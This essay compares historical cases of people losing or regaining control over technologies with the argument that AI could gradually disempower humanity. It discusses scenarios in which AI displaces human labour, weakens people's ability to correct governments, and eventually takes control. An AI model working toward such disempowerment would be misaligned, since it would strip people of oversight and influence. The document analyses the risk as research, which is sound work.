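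People can also do well without being needed. Rich countries spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their children would otherwise have to support them. British factory children could neither vote nor organise a union, but Parliament limited their hours in 1833. Laws, votes and sympathy can protect people who have little bargaining power, though in both cases the government still depended on many other people's work and taxes.

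Kuwait's government may come closest to not needing taxes from any of its voters. Oil pays for most of the budget, and most citizens with jobs work for the state. Kuwait also had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, which often questioned ministers and blocked their plans. In May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. The government kept paying citizens' salaries, but they couldn't press him to restore parliament by withholding taxes, because they paid none.

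## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten cases using the same four questions. They include the suspension of Kuwait's parliament, which took a single decision by the emir, and most of humanity's shift to farming, which nobody decided on. The table also gives the time from a documented warning or protest to the first major correction. Some of the starting dates are debatable. For example, slavery had organised opponents long before Virginia's legislature debated ending it in 1832.

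| Case | Choice | Benefit | Correction | Breadth | Main mechanism | Warning to correction | Scale of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Many small steps, no overall decision | Worse health at first, large gains much later | Only while populations were small | Many villagers, but not displaced foragers | Population growth, competition for land | Never in crowded regions | Local |
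| Factory machinery | Owners and Parliament decided | Owners first, most workers later, hand weavers least | Working conditions, not the machines | Under a tenth of men could vote | Competition between firms, state force | 22 years (1811–1833) | National |
| Firearms in Japan | Rulers decided | Peace, and privileges for samurai | Rulers rearmed quickly | Rulers, with some village control of use | Weak rivalry until 1853 | 14 years (1841–1855) | National |
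| Nuclear weapons | Governments chose each programme, nobody chose the total | Perhaps prevented a major war, harmed people near tests | Fewer tests and warheads, no abolition | A few leaders and officials | Military rivalry | 17 years to a partial test ban (1946–1963) | Between states |
| Cars in cities | Families and officials each chose a part | Access, at the cost of many deaths | One street or district at a time | Voters and motorists, not children | Momentum, worsening alternatives | About 5 years in the Netherlands, a century in New York | City or national |
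| Fossil fuels | Warming unintended at first, later partly chosen | Very large, but others bear much of the harm | Slower growth, no lasting fall yet | Governments, by consensus | Free-riding, long-lived equipment | None worldwide after 34 years | National |
| CFCs | Damage unintended, ban deliberate | Useful but replaceable | Almost complete | Governments of every country | Free-riding, which trade rules countered | 13 years (1974–1987) | Global |
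| Cotton slavery | Planters and governments decided | Owners | Abolition, through war | Enslaved people had no say | Force | 33 years (1832–1865) | National |
| Oil states | Rulers decided | Often citizens, less often migrants | Often after oil runs down | Mostly rulers | Revenue without taxes | Varies | National |
| Tobacco companies | Executives decided | Owners | Lawsuits and a settlement | Few outside the companies knew the facts | Concealment | About 40 years | National |

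In half of these cases, somebody was in firm control throughout. Mill owners, shoguns, planters, oil rulers and tobacco executives mostly got what they wanted, and the people they harmed had little say. Farming, the size of nuclear arsenals, car-dependent cities and global warming are better examples of overall outcomes that nobody chose.

### Rivals without a common authority

The table partly supports the idea that people lose control more often when rivals compete and nobody has authority over all of them. Parliament could change the rules for every British mill at once, while competing states, with no such authority over them, have kept their nuclear weapons and most of their fossil fuels.

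CFCs are the hardest case for this idea, because countries ended almost all production of them without a world government. The ozone treaty's fund and trade rules made joining worthwhile even for countries with less at stake. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union nothing comparable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons researchers draw from nuclear history, cites the argument that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. It also describes the years after 1945 as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The lack of a world government made agreement difficult, but a better offer to the Soviet Union might have had some chance.

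A common authority doesn't guarantee correction either. American cities could have restricted cars at any time, but for most of a century they did little. Congress had authority over every slave state, and in 1850 it used it to help owners recapture people who had escaped. A government with authority over the rivals gives people one more way to correct a technology, but they still need enough influence to make that government act.

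### Visible harm, a substitute and an organised group

Dutch campaigners against dangerous streets were well organised, could point to hundreds of dead children, and had the bicycle as a cheap substitute for many car journeys. Such advantages were not enough to bring about a correction for the weavers and knitters of 1812, whose losses were plain and whose old methods still worked, because Parliament did not have to answer to them.

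People can also restrict a technology before it does any visible harm. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to ban in 1995 before armies had used them in battle. Protests also helped bring about an informal halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops in Europe by 1999, although the crops had caused no disaster there, according to Harrison (2023) in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. Both technologies were new, though. Among the established technologies in the table, the clearest example of early restriction is the American ban on CFCs in most aerosol sprays, which came before anyone had measured ozone loss.

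The contribution of organised groups is hard to estimate. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of the first national CFC bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, and of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10 to 30. He spent only a few hours on each case, so these are rough guesses. He also chose cases that had involved protests, so we can't tell from them how often people control a technology without protests.

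The importance of substitutes is easier to defend. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and oil. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because those weapons have no substitute. They add that Britain failed to stop smugglers from taking its industrial machinery designs abroad in the early 1800s, and that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work, so they stand to gain if people believe that resistance is useless. Even so, their argument about substitutes fits the contrast between CFCs and fossil fuels fairly well.

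But people can create substitutes. Governments signed the ozone treaty before industry had proven replacements for CFCs in refrigerators, and they subsidised solar panels for decades before these could compete with coal. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago cites renewable energy to make this point against Barnett and colleagues. He also objects that their view can't be disproved, because whenever people leave a technology unbuilt, a determinist can say it offered no decisive advantage.

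Sweden's abandoned nuclear weapons programme is a useful test because few people in the 1950s would have called the bomb unimportant to a small country near the Soviet Union. Humanity still has the bomb, as Barnett and colleagues could reply, but that supports only the claim that somebody will build a powerful technology, not that every country must.

### Local and global reversals

In eight of the ten rows, any correction that occurred was local or national. Part of the reason is that at least one country giving up a technology is much more likely than all of them doing so, even when they aren't rivals. If ten countries each had an even chance of giving it up and decided independently, there would be a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5^10) that at least one did, but only a 0.1 percent chance that all ten did.

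Most technologies in the table also never needed a worldwide reversal. Dutch streets, for example, became safer regardless of what happened in Houston. Only nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and CFCs threatened people everywhere. Countries have corrected the problem almost completely for CFCs, partly for nuclear weapons and hardly at all for fossil fuels. Three cases are too few to support a general rule that global correction fails.

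### Technologies that people dropped

All ten cases are well known because the technologies became important. A technology that people considered and abandoned leaves historians much less to write about. Two research projects have tried to find such cases.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. A company that drops a product because it wouldn't sell does not count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that they had investigated by late 2023: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect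 volunteers.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. These norms are mostly local. France, for example, accepts nuclear power far more readily than Italy does. But scientists have influence across borders, and climate scientists helped keep geoengineering research rare in many countries. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development, because its costs then fall more slowly.

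Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Testing Covid vaccines faster might have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. Geoengineering is a better example of strong temptation. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, a country that received 5 percent of the benefit would gain $50 billion for $10 billion. On these figures, a large country had a reason to act alone, although it would also have had to consider the side effects and its neighbours' anger.

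Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected a much longer list. *Paths Untaken* (2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. In forum comments, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and said his ratings of the strength of restraint were subjective. The list is broader than his definition because it includes unintended delays, such as the thousands of years weavers went without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody had thought of it. It also includes Japan's supposed ban on guns, which historians reject. Maas acknowledges in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, the forum version of his essay, that many of the cases need further study.

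Well-known examples of restraint are often incomplete:

- **Biological weapons.** Governments banned them by treaty in 1972, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them.
- **Germline editing**, which changes genes that children will pass on. Making gene-edited babies is illegal, but a New York startup called Origin Genomics is pressing people to reconsider, according to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, and researchers continue to edit embryos in the laboratory.
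- **Supersonic airliners.** The United States stopped funding Boeing's in 1971 and banned supersonic flights over land in 1973, but in June 2026 its aviation regulator proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, as Maharishi (2026) reports in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*.

### Why these lists give no rate of failure

We can't estimate how often people lose control of a technology from famous cases or from lists of technologies that people chose to abandon. Suppose people lost control of 40 dangerous technologies and deliberately abandoned another 160, so the true rate of lost control is 20 percent. If historians remember 30 of the 40 but only 10 of the 160, someone relying on their books would calculate a rate of 75 percent. A researcher who looks only for abandoned technologies will find none that escaped control. Collecting more cases in either way would not remove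 the error.

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they forget unbuilt technologies, or assume later that these would never have worked. That seems right, but people can also mistake a technology's failure for restraint. More than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against Boeing's supersonic airliner, but its costs were also rising rapidly and its engineers had serious technical problems. Maas says electric cars declined in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range may be enough to explain the decline.

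The result also depends on whether a case is a whole technology or a single national programme. Nuclear weapons are one technology, which humanity has failed to give up. But Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered, and nine countries have the bomb today. If each programme belonged to a different country, 71 to 76 percent of them ended without a lasting arsenal.

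Many cases are also unfinished. America's ban on supersonic flight over land looked settled for half a century, but it may end when the regulator completes its noise standards, which are due by mid-2027 according to *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026). Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about human cloning, which has been possible for only about a generation. Apparent losses of control may also prove temporary, since countries may yet stop burning fossil fuels.

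A better method would be to take all the technologies that forecasters expected in, say, 1950 and find out what happened to each. Lists of cases where people held back can still disprove the claim that people never give up anything valuable, and can suggest causes, especially if they include failures. Sandberg compares failed and successful bans and finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and easy to see, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces the rules. The guns in Japanese villages were small and common, but their owners rarely fired on people, partly because a single government threatened severe punishment. Sandberg adds that no ban he examined was completely effective.

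### Which mechanism predicted best

Momentum theory correctly predicts that people with money and careers in a technology will defend it, as American car dealers and oil companies did. DuPont also resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade, but it had much less at stake than an oil company and gave way between 1986 and 1988. Crises also made old systems easier to change, as the theory predicts. The 1973 oil shock helped Dutch campaigners and pushed France towards nuclear power. The theory is less accurate in predicting that technologies become harder to control as they age. Lancashire's weavers failed to limit the power loom when it was barely profitable, whereas governments agreed to cut CFCs when they were more than fifty years old.

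Lock-in explains Sweden's change to driving on the right and the success of large subsidies for solar power. It fits New York less well, because a fairly modest toll reduced traffic into central Manhattan, and small incentives should fail against a technology that is truly locked in. Lock-in also implies that a coordinated switch should need little enforcement afterwards, since the new standard should sustain itself. But some Chinese foam makers went back to an illegal CFC because it was cheaper.

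Competition between groups best explains why Japan rearmed so fast after 1853 and why no nuclear power has disarmed while it faced an armed rival. Sweden is the clearest case that contradicts this theory. The theory also implies that people have more freedom where competition is weak, but it does not predict how they will use that freedom. American cities posed little threat to one another, for example, and people still rebuilt them around cars.

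## What the record implies for gradual disempowerment by AI

In all of these cases, people still did most of the work, including the thinking. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this, and that people would then lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some writers who compare AI with earlier technologies think humanity never had much control to lose, some think it has already lost a good deal, and others expect people to resist as they did before.

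Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean setting the direction a society takes, securing a minimum level of welfare, or being able to correct what goes wrong. Kuwait shows that people can have one of these without the others. Its citizens never decided how much oil the world would burn, so they had little control over the direction of the economy they lived on. When the emir suspended parliament in 2024, they lost much of their ability to correct their government. But they kept their salaries, which secured them a minimum level of welfare.

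### Was there any control to lose?

Ben Garfinkel argues that humanity "has never controlled its own future". Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, or that states, widespread slavery and stricter divisions between men and women would follow. He thinks no generation really chooses what comes next while groups compete strongly or societies drift at random. He is therefore unsure what people mean when they worry about losing control of the future to AI.

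The spread of farming supports Garfinkel's view, as does the growth of nuclear arsenals to 70,000 warheads. The ban on CFCs does not, because governments chose that outcome together and largely achieved it. But the ban covered only one group of chemicals, and Garfinkel is talking about the whole course of history.

He suggests replacing the vague worry with clearer ones: that people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, that they might be unusually unhappy with the world they live in, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle its own future. He illustrates the difference with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have hardly less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less control over their own lives. He adds that any of these things could happen even if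 AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. The Baruch Plan, for instance, failed because of politics, not because of the bomb's design.

One reply to Garfinkel is that AI could cause humanity to lose its potential to control its future, even if humanity has never used that potential. The historical record gives this some support. Early farmers in China and Mexico could not have made an agreement with each other, since neither group knew the other existed. By 1987, governments were able to negotiate a treaty that every country eventually joined. People's potential for collective control seems to have grown a great deal, even if they have seldom used it on a global scale.

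A bolder version of the reply is that AI will take control one way or another, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last chance to have any control. The commenter who proposed this accepted that it is less likely to be true than the milder version, but thought it important enough to act on. Earlier cases can't show whether a chance would be the last, because no earlier technology could make decisions in people's place. They do give a reason to be careful about wanting to settle the future permanently. Garfinkel notes that missing such a chance is bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than the default outcome. If the American government of 1850 had been able to settle the future permanently, that future might have included slavery.

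Whether humanity had control also depends on who counts as humanity. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Control is always held by someone at a particular level, so a shipping company can control its fleet while nobody controls the volume of world trade. They describe humanity as having no defined centre of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way to notice and fix its mistakes. They also write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, but this is hard to reconcile with their description, which fits the cases better.

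In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson reached a conclusion close to Garfinkel's by considering how values change. He argued that human cultures can take very different forms and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times today's rate, ten years would bring as much cultural change as five hundred years do now. People's descendants, human or machine, would then have values that today's people would reject. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future.

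One reader objected that Hanson's comparison plays down an important difference: in the scenarios people fear most, everyone dies. Hanson asks in turn how sure anyone is that human descendants would treat older generations better. Part of the answer is that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, a point that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* credits to Kulveit and colleagues. A culture that machines sustained would not have to. This distinguishes AI from every earlier technology, but the need for productive people protected them very little, since cotton plantations met it with slavery.

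Hanson also believes that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. The evidence for that is mixed. Swedes voted heavily against driving on the right, but Cincinnati's voters refused to limit the speed of cars even after seeing what cars did to children.

### Had people already lost control before AI?

An August 2026 forum essay accepts most of the argument for gradual disempowerment but disputes its starting point. Its author thinks that people were already getting worse at reasoning together before AI, and their institutions worse at fixing problems, and that AI will therefore take over faster and with less resistance.

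The forum essay partly answers Sahoo (2026), who argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. They will delegate more decisions to AI, people will get out of practice at making them, and eventually nobody will be able to challenge the results. People would keep their votes and formal authority, but these would no longer have much effect. In Sahoo's account, people's abilities decline because they delegate, whereas in the essay the decline starts before they delegate.

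American reading scores support the essay's order of events. The share of adults in the lowest literacy groups rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so chatbots can hardly explain much of that rise. The essay's other evidence is weaker. It relies on Gilens and Page's finding that average Americans have almost no influence on policy, which later researchers showed to be exaggerated. It also cites the 1987 repeal of an American rule requiring broadcasters to inform the public fairly, but it does not establish that people have governed themselves worse since. Its author describes the essay as a synthesis by a newcomer to the field.

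The longer history makes the idea that people have recently lost influence less convincing. Most British workers in 1812 could not vote, and enslaved Americans had no say in the laws that held them. Most people had little influence to begin with, and many gained more over the next two centuries.

This history is also a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because they claim only that present systems are somewhat aligned with what people want. If people achieved the Factory Acts, abolition and the ozone treaty from such poor starting points, then correction does not require a healthy society. But those people had time, and nothing else was available to do their work.

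### Will people push back?

Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for describing societies that slide towards disaster almost unopposed. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička expects opposing reactions too, with people who lose work or freedom organising against AI and slowing its spread. His historical examples are the Luddites and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He also cites more recent attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the Writers Guild of America's demand for rules on AI during its 2023 contract dispute. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who he thinks may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

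Jedlička is right that conflict is likely, because in most of the cases people who understood that a technology was harming them tried to stop it. But they succeeded much less often, and Jedlička concedes that revolts like the Luddites' often had only a short-lived direct effect. After years of strikes and riots, a society could still end up where it would have without them. Strikes also depend on what the strikers can withhold. Film writers could put pressure on studios in 2023 because the studios still needed them to write scripts, but a studio whose AI wrote equally good ones could let a strike go on indefinitely.

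He also gives a reason why resistance might fail. He expects employees, suppliers and investors who depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that defends it, as car dealers and motoring clubs defended the car. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the outcome is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Most of the earlier corrections were local or national too, and they lasted because neighbours had little power to undo them. A country could probably keep restrictions on AI in its schools, but it might not be able to keep them in its army if its rivals' armies adopted it.

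Sometimes a company reverses course without any protest. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, introduced an AI assistant and said it did the work of 700 customer service agents. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a human agent. Service quality later fell, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far and promised to rehire people.

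Klarna corrected its mistake because the AI did parts of the job badly and the company could still hire experienced people. If the AI had done the whole job better than people could, the same commercial pressure would have kept it in place.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about human control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to turn models into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. They argue in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, which gives everyone from office managers to legislators a chance to shape the results. They expect a growing part of human work to be controlling AI.

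A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that a gradual effect doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The cases support this. Farming spread more slowly than anything else in the record, and it was the hardest to undo. Slow change gives people time to act, but it can also keep them from noticing that there is anything to act on. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a sudden leap, so it is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable.

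Their expectation about work matters more than their timetable. Suppose a tax office with 1,000 clerks gives their work to AI and keeps 50 of them to supervise it. If the office can't run without those 50, they can stop the government's income by walking out, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978. The other 950 have lost that power. Humans would still be in control in a sense, but far fewer of them.

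Supervisors also have to check what they approve. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a cup called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, as Chin and colleagues relate it, the slogan came from an AI tool that someone had asked for a rhyme. Seven people helped approve the promotion, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later without approval. The public then boycotted the company, and its chief executive lost his job. Because the company still needed its customers' money, they could correct it after its own staff had failed to.

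### Is AI replacing people yet?

The American economy has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did before the pandemic. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, attribute the estimate to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

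The figure depends on the trend the researchers used. White-collar jobs grew fairly steadily from 2005 to 2019, and at that pace there would now be about 33.4 million. The actual number is 31.9 million, which is 4.5 percent lower. If annual growth had been roughly 0.65 percentage points lower since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the whole gap (0.9935^7 ≈ 0.955). The researchers point to higher interest rates and to companies that hired too many people during the pandemic.

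Entry-level vacancies are better evidence that AI is partly responsible. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates might have hit those industries harder, but they don't obviously explain why beginners would suffer most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13 percent less, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries.

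Other researchers have found that AI has had little effect on overall employment. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the mix of occupations in the United States stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. *What is really happening to jobs*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, concludes that the overall effect is probably small but that AI may explain part of the difficulty new graduates face. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the writer Derek Thompson had come to agree with them that AI was affecting work slowly. His reasons included unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

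These findings are compatible if employers are keeping their current staff and hiring fewer beginners. The history of weaving suggests caution about how much to blame on AI this early, because hand weavers' pay fell steeply before Britain had enough power looms to explain it. But the looms later destroyed the trade, so a small effect now would not be a reason to relax.

A hiring slowdown could weaken people's ability to correct AI even if unemployment stays low. Nottingham's knitters knew one another and could negotiate with their employers, whereas an unhired graduate has no employer to strike against and may never learn that a particular job would have existed. The American researchers also warn that young workers could miss the experience they need to advance. If companies train few beginners for ten years, a company that regrets replacing its staff may find no trained workers to hire,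 much as the orchard owners found their miller gone.

Governments could respond with money or with jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to spend some of the gains from AI on employing people in care, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Cash would guarantee people a minimum level of welfare, while jobs that others depend on would also give them bargaining power. Jobs created only to keep people busy would give them much less, since nobody would suffer if they went on strike.

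### What earlier corrections relied on

A simple reason to think AI will be different is that people corrected earlier technologies by striking, voting or refusing orders, and AI could leave them with nothing to withhold. The record supports only part of this. In most of the cases where people did correct something, they did not do it by withdrawing their labour:

| Correction | What brought it about | How AI could weaken it |
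|---|---|---|
| Factory hours, 1833 and 1847 | Laws, passed when most workers could not vote | Not directly |
| American slavery, 1865 | War, and the flight of half a million people | Armies could need fewer soldiers |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Public alarm and diplomacy | Not directly |
| Dutch streets, 1970s | Protest and lobbying | Governments could depend less on citizens |
| CFCs, from 1978 | Consumers, scientists and a treaty | People with lower incomes could buy less |
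| Tobacco, 1998 | Leaked documents and lawsuits | Companies could have fewer employees to leak |

The table includes only one large withdrawal of labour, the flight of enslaved people from the plantations. On this evidence, people who had lost their jobs to AI could still protest, sue, negotiate treaties and elect governments.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. Each government in the table depended on its people's work, and on taxes from it, even when that dependence played no visible part in the correction. Because this condition never changed, the cases can't show how much it mattered. It may have been necessary for every correction without anyone noticing. Only the oil states come close to testing it, and the evidence from them is disputed. Norway's democracy survived the discovery of oil, which gives some hope that well-established democracies could survive AI, although Norwegians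 still work and pay taxes.

People might also feel little need to correct anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over where civilisation goes. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the early stages would probably be very good for the average person, because nearly every product and service would become cheaper. He admitted he had no decisive argument that people would end up with nothing, and thought they might keep a small share of the wealth forever. He worries about a later stage, when the machine economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce.

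For example, people might need 20 percent of a country's electricity, while the machine economy uses 1 percent and doubles its use every two years. If the supply stays the same, machines will use 64 percent after twelve years, and people will still have all they need. Within another year, machines and people together will need more than the total supply. People would have had little reason to object during the first twelve years, and by the time they did, they might no longer be able to do so effectively. Mumford thought his contemporaries had accepted a similar bargain, although they still had their jobs.

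Of the three kinds of control, the history gives the best evidence about correction, because so many people tried it and recorded what happened. It suggests that people had little control over the overall direction of their societies, and so that AI mainly threatens the control they might gain in future. It offers the least guidance about welfare, since hardly any society has had to decide how to treat a majority whose work it did not need. Pensioners and Kuwaiti citizens have done well without employers needing their work, but other people's labour or a rare natural resource paid for their living.

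Speed could matter as much as leverage. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. A treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the first warning about them, and an effective factory law came 22 years after the Luddites. With AI, people may not have that long to act, even if they keep every means of correction they had in those cases.

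### Can rival developers hold back?

If people do not have enough time, AI developers could give them more by slowing down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

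The lawsuit shows that developers who wanted to hold back together would face a legal risk as well as a commercial one, though it does not show that the companies agreed to slow down or that any of them did so. Competition law exists to protect customers from companies that agree to offer them less, and here customers used it against a possible form of restraint. The problem for the Nottingham hosiers who agreed on prices in 1811 was that nobody could make the others comply. A government could solve both problems by setting a limit itself, as Parliament did with factory hours.

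Foreign rivals would remain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting the spread of AI is harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the main techniques are widely known and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They expect adversaries to match the most advanced systems within months. If a rival is four months behind and makes steady progress, a developer that stops alone for six months will end up two months behind. They would therefore rather make society resilient to AI's harms than restrict who can build it.

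"Gradual Disempowerment" may underestimate what agreements can do. Sandberg found that bans work best when the equipment is large, expensive and easy to see, and the data centres that train the most advanced models fit that description better than the models themselves do. The ozone treaty also worked without a world government, because its members made it costly for countries to stay out. Nobody has yet offered the main rivals in AI a similar bargain, so their failure to hold back so far doesn't show that they never would.

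### Which premise to reword

Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that societal systems broadly reward and produce outcomes that people want. The cases don't support this as a general description of the past. The claim is also stronger than necessary for the argument, and it is open to the objection that plantations, arms races and global warming were never what most people wanted.

A better first premise would be that large systems have often failed the people who lived with them, but that those people have sometimes corrected the systems. They could do this when they could withhold something others depended on, or when a government had its own reasons to help them. AI threatens both conditions if it replaces people's work and makes governments less reliant on them. The second step of the argument would then have to change too, because others' dependence on their labour did not protect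 people who could not refuse to work.

Reworded this way, the argument no longer conflicts with Garfinkel's history or with the forum essay's doubts about present institutions. It is also easier to test. Researchers could record how often organisations that have handed work to AI give it back to people after complaints, how long that takes, and whether they can still find people who know how to do the job.

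History gives much less support to the last step, that the loss would be practically permanent. Crowded farming regions and a warmer climate come closest to being irreversible, but for physical reasons. The regions had too many people to live on wild food, and the air holds too much carbon dioxide. Where people lacked political power, as British workers and enslaved Americans did, they or their descendants eventually gained some. An argument that a loss of influence to AI would be different has to rest on what AI can do, such as replacing the soldiers and officials who might otherwise change sides.
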